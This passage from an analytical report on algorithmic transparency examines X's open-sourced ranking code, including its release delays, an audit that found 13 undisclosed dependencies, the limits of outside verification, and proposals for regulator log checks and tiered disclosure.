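The law gives operators little guidance on when to update their disclosures. The DSA requires platforms to tell users about significant changes to their terms, which must include the main parameters. Very large services must also assess risks before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. But the DSA sets no deadline for correcting the description after the ranking changes. The EU's 2019 regulation requires search engines to keep their descriptions up to date, and China gives services ten working days to report changes to their official filing. None of these rules clearly requires an operator to tell people that they are in a ranking experiment.

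Rules that require platforms to keep their disclosures current can also reward vagueness. A platform that discloses only that "your interactions matter most" can change its ranking almost completely without updating its disclosure, while one that publishes exact figures has to keep correcting them. Regulators could offset this by requiring a few specific figures from every platform.

### How well X kept to its own timetable

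PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Musk's promise to publish X's code within seven days and then every four weeks, "with comprehensive developer notes". The first release, on 20 January 2026, came three days late. The second followed after 115 days and the third, on 13 August, after another 90. By then, X had made two of the seven updates due after the first release.

Because of the delays, people who read the public code had outdated information. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X began to favour replies from people whom a user follows on 13 July. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, as saying that data about mutual follows had been "missing from the algo". People who saw Bier's post knew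 about the change that day, but the latest public code dated from May and was not updated for another month. Two days later, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase. Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

X has done much better since August. Mick found new values for the "not interested" weight in late September, mid-October, early November and early December, and other changes dated 19 and 24 November. By then X seems to have been publishing about once a week, much more often than it promised. This evidence comes from one person, who reads the releases with the help of an AI model.

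Frequent releases create a different problem because hardly anyone can keep up with them by reading the code. The early December release alone changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines. X's users depend on volunteers like Mick to tell them what has changed, and volunteers can make mistakes or lose interest.

### What an audit of X's code found

Bekavac and Mayer's audit, published in November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to find out what outsiders can learn from such a release. Code audits are rare. A 2025 review of 176 studies of algorithms found only one in which researchers read source code, and it wasn't about a recommender system.

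The audit covers the repository that X updated in September 2025, not the rewritten system that X first published in January 2026. This was partly because X's help pages and transparency materials referred to the older repository. X had therefore failed to keep its disclosure current, since users who followed its links would have reached code that it had since rewritten.

The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished timeline. They first used X's public statements to list the parts worth checking, such as Grok and the paid checkmark. They then found where the timeline code used each part and set aside anything that the current system never calls. They traced every input to the remaining parts back until they found its origin in the repository or reached something X had not released, which they call a dead end. Finally,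 they sorted the parts into four classes.

| Class | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The 48-hour age limit on posts |
| II, parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | The discount on strangers' posts |
| III, interface only | That the code asks another service for an answer | Grok's labels |
| IV, opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

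The parts that matter most to users, which decide what X removes and how it orders the rest, mostly fell into the last two classes. The audit found 13 dead ends in the code that the current system uses:

| What the release lacks | Dead ends | What outsiders can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranking models | 2 | How X scores posts, and how much a paid checkmark counts |
| Scores for shared interests and account reputation | 2 | How these scores affect the ranking |
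| Grok's instructions, label definitions and topic codes | 3 | How a post earns a label such as "spam" |
| Lists and products that X keeps elsewhere | 4 | What makes a post "evergreen", how X assigns gold and grey checkmarks, and how it picks videos for a carousel |
| The values of 30 weights and various switches | 2 | Which reactions X rewards, and which parts run at all |

The search was harder because X had left three unused ranking pipelines from 2023 in the repository. These pipelines refer to 36 parameters that the release doesn't define, including 17 engagement weights. An auditor who hadn't checked whether the code was still in use could have reported 49 gaps instead of 13, and criticised X for mechanisms it had already retired.

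Bekavac and Mayer ask platforms for four things that would close most of these gaps. They want platforms to describe each language model's instructions, training goals and accuracy for every label, and to publish the values they actually use, including those for each experiment group. They also ask platforms to list the parts in use, so that auditors don't study dead code, and to release new versions in step with the live system, so that auditors can date their findings.

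The August 2026 release supplied part of this for the rewritten system. X published the weights, probably the most useful missing item for users, along with filters and the model's configuration. According to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot, the public code became 10 to 15 times larger, and X's vice president of product said people could run the ranker themselves. X still withheld Grok's instructions, several severity cut-offs and the trained values of the live ranking model. *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to that release, also lists the ad auction and the method for building a record of each user's past actions.

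X's more frequent releases since September also partly meet the fourth request. Because X rewrote the system, the 13 dead ends don't map one-to-one onto the new code, and somebody would have to repeat the audit to learn how many remain.

### Why outsiders can't confirm what is running

When Twitter first published its code in 2023, Musk said anyone could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Even a complete release would not guarantee this, because outsiders can't see which code a company's servers are running. Slashdot readers raised this problem within days of the August release. One expected the code to be mostly genuine, but not the "levers" that X could pull on the live system.

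To reproduce a feed, an outsider would need the live model, the candidate posts available at that moment and the viewer's history. Without them, a difference between the public ranker's list and the real feed does not show that the disclosure is false, since the public model is not the one that serves users. A match would also prove little, because a company could run the published code for everyone and then apply one unpublished step to a few accounts.

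Outsiders can still show that some statements are false. X's published code drops posts from the For You ranking after 48 hours. If volunteers recorded their feeds and kept finding five-day-old posts among the ranked ones, the published rule would be wrong or incomplete. They would have to exclude the video carousel, which might follow different rules. Finding no old posts would make the rule more believable but wouldn't prove that X runs the published code.

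Musk promised in July that X would invite third parties to verify that the running system matched the public code, according to *馬斯克：X 全面開源* (2026) from the Taiwanese site TechNews. No results of such a review seem to have appeared yet.

### Regulators, independent tests and tailored disclosure

Regulators are in the best position to check that a disclosure is true. Under the DSA, they can require a very large platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender, and approved researchers can request data that isn't public. The DSA's rules for researchers don't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer note that they don't exclude it.

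A regulator could pick 1,000 past feed requests at random and have the platform's engineers run the archived version on the saved inputs. If the platform had also saved any random numbers the ranking used, the new lists should match the recorded ones exactly. A few mismatches might come from software faults, but a pattern that favoured certain accounts would suggest an unpublished step in the ranking.

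This check depends on accurate logs. A platform could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would reveal later edits, but not entries that were wrong from the start. To find those, the regulator could compare some entries with feeds that volunteers had recorded independently.

Legal access can also be slow and disputed. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including one over researchers' access to data. Because the public couldn't see most of the evidence, it would also have to trust the regulator's conclusion.

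Independent tests don't need the platform's permission, and they measure what people actually receive, but they rarely identify the cause. Twitter's own researchers found that in six of the seven countries they compared, the ranking boosted mainstream right-wing politics more than left-wing politics. An outsider who found such a pattern today couldn't tell whether it came from the choice of candidate posts, the weights, the trained model or paid checkmarks. Bekavac and Mayer therefore recommend using tests to find an effect and code to trace its source.

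Platforms may object that this much access would help spammers and competitors. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept that such concerns are sometimes legitimate but argue that companies shouldn't decide when they are, because a company that wants to hide a biased or careless system has the same incentive to claim secrecy as one with a real secret. Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosing different information to the people a system makes decisions about, to the wider public and to competitors.

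Their proposal starts with information that is safe to publish, such as how often a system makes mistakes and whom they affect. If errors fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly in one direction, the law would presume that the company has to disclose more, unless it can justify the pattern. Take the earlier adult-content filter, which wrongly hides one group's posts three times as often as everyone else's. Publishing the two error rates wouldn't help anyone evade the filter. The operator would then have to explain the gap, and perhaps show its label definitions to an auditor, without revealing them to spammers.

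The proposal suits filters better than rankings, because reviewers can usually agree on whether a post is pornographic, but there is no correct answer to whether it should be third or eighth in somebody's feed. For rankings, an operator's own disclosure could serve as the standard. If the operator reports that 36% of the posts in its feed are high quality and an auditor finds 25%, that error could trigger the same demand for more information.

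An operator that discovers an error in its disclosure should correct it and state how long it was wrong, because people may have relied on it. For example, the correction could say, "From 3 to 24 November, this page said that payment did not affect the order of hotels. It affected about one search in fifty."
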